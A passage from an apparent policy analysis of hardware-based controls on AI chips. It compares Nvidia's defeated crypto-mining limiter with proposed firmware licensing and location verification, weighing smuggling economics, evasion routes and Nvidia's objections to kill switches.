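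A smuggled AI chip is worth far more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a smuggler has 2,400 chips, each worth $25,000 if it works and nothing if the restriction holds. If a method of defeating the restriction cost $5 million to develop and $1,000 per chip to apply, the total would be about $3,100 per chip. At that price, the physical work would not be enough of a deterrent by itself. The risk of breaking the chip may matter more. If one attempt in five destroyed a chip, the average loss would be $5,000 per attempt, more than the labour and development together.

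The number of chips an attacker would have to alter helps the defender somewhat. According to O'Gara and colleagues, developers of the most advanced models may use more than 100,000 H100s. At two hours per chip, altering that many would take 100 people about a year. A government could afford this, but it would be hard to hide.

The table compares the limiter with licensing and location checks. It assumes that the proposals work as their designers intend.

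| | Mining limiter | Firmware licensing | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Type of work | A signed licence | Time taken to answer a server |
| How a user might evade it | Pace the work, or bypass the limiter in software | Apply under a false name, reuse licences, or disable the check | Copy the chip's key to another device |
| Old software | Still worked on most cards already sold | Blocked once the owner has updated | Depends on the design |
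| Contact after sale | None needed | Regular licence renewals | Regular answers to a server |
| If contact stops | Card keeps working | Chip stops when its licence runs out | Regulator notices, but the chip keeps working unless a licence depends on the answer |
| Penalty for evasion | None evident | Loss of licences, possible prosecution | Loss of export approval, possible prosecution |
| Gain from a full bypass | Up to twice the mining speed | Use of a chip that would otherwise stop | Use of the chip in a prohibited country |

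### Nvidia's objections and US policy

In October 2023 the US Department of Commerce invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and said that chips with such features might be exempt from some export controls. CNAS recommended easing exports to certain countries for chips that can verify their location. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to develop the technology. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to develop the mining limiter, but it lost little when the limiter failed because it still sold the cards. A manufacturer whose export approval depended on a restriction would have more reason to repair it, and perhaps also to play down its faults. Petrie recommends independent testing for a similar reason.

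Nvidia opposes building remote shutdown into its chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says hard-coded, single-point controls are always a bad idea and argues that they would help hackers. It points out that hospitals, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars use Nvidia's GPUs.

The objection applies most directly to a switch that someone could use at any time without the owner's consent. CNAS also rejects such a switch and describes licences that expire predictably. Its proposals are mainly for data-centre chips. But a restriction that is harder to escape can do more harm when it malfunctions. If an attacker disabled the system that issues licences, legitimate owners would lose the use of their chips as their current licences expired. The mining limiter carried no such risk, because a card that lost it mined faster.

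### How much the limiter's failure proves

Few proposals for AI chips discuss the limiter. Petrie mentions it only to compare how hard the two systems are to build. Longview Philanthropy cites it alongside the iPhone as an example of a chip enforcing rules about its own use. Longview writes that Nvidia "restricts" mining on some of its GPUs, but doesn't mention that miners had defeated the restriction and Nvidia had since removed it. CNAS's December 2024 working paper uses other precedents, such as the iPhone and protection against cheating in video games.

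The pessimistic view is that owners will eventually defeat any restriction on a chip they hold. The limiter and the RTX 4090 support this view. Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have also repeatedly broken the protected areas in ordinary processors. An owner can try as often as necessary and needs to succeed only once if the method works on every chip. Governments also have far larger budgets than the developers of mining software.

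Those who think the case proves little can point to the limiter's weakness. It had to recognise one type of work without disturbing games, and it let the card run at full speed when parts of the limiter crashed. Nvidia itself signed and released a driver that lifted the limit. The cards needed no further contact with Nvidia, and their owners risked nothing by experimenting. A licensing chip with good rollback protection would differ on all these points except the risk of a faulty release.

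This second argument is right about how the limiter failed, but it doesn't show that a stronger design would hold. The methods miners made public worked through software, and none required forging a signature or opening a chip. Because miners had no need to try anything harder, the case can't show how long the stronger parts of a chip's security would last against someone who had to break them.

A restriction may also be useful if it lasts for only part of a chip's working life. The second version of the limiter kept most cards below full speed for almost a year of the 16 months between its introduction and the end of Ethereum mining, though for most of that time miners were getting about 70% of full speed. If a restriction on AI chips failed to the same degree, a developer would need about 43% more chips to do the same work. That would seriously hinder a developer who can barely obtain chips,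 but only slightly hinder one with a reliable smuggler.
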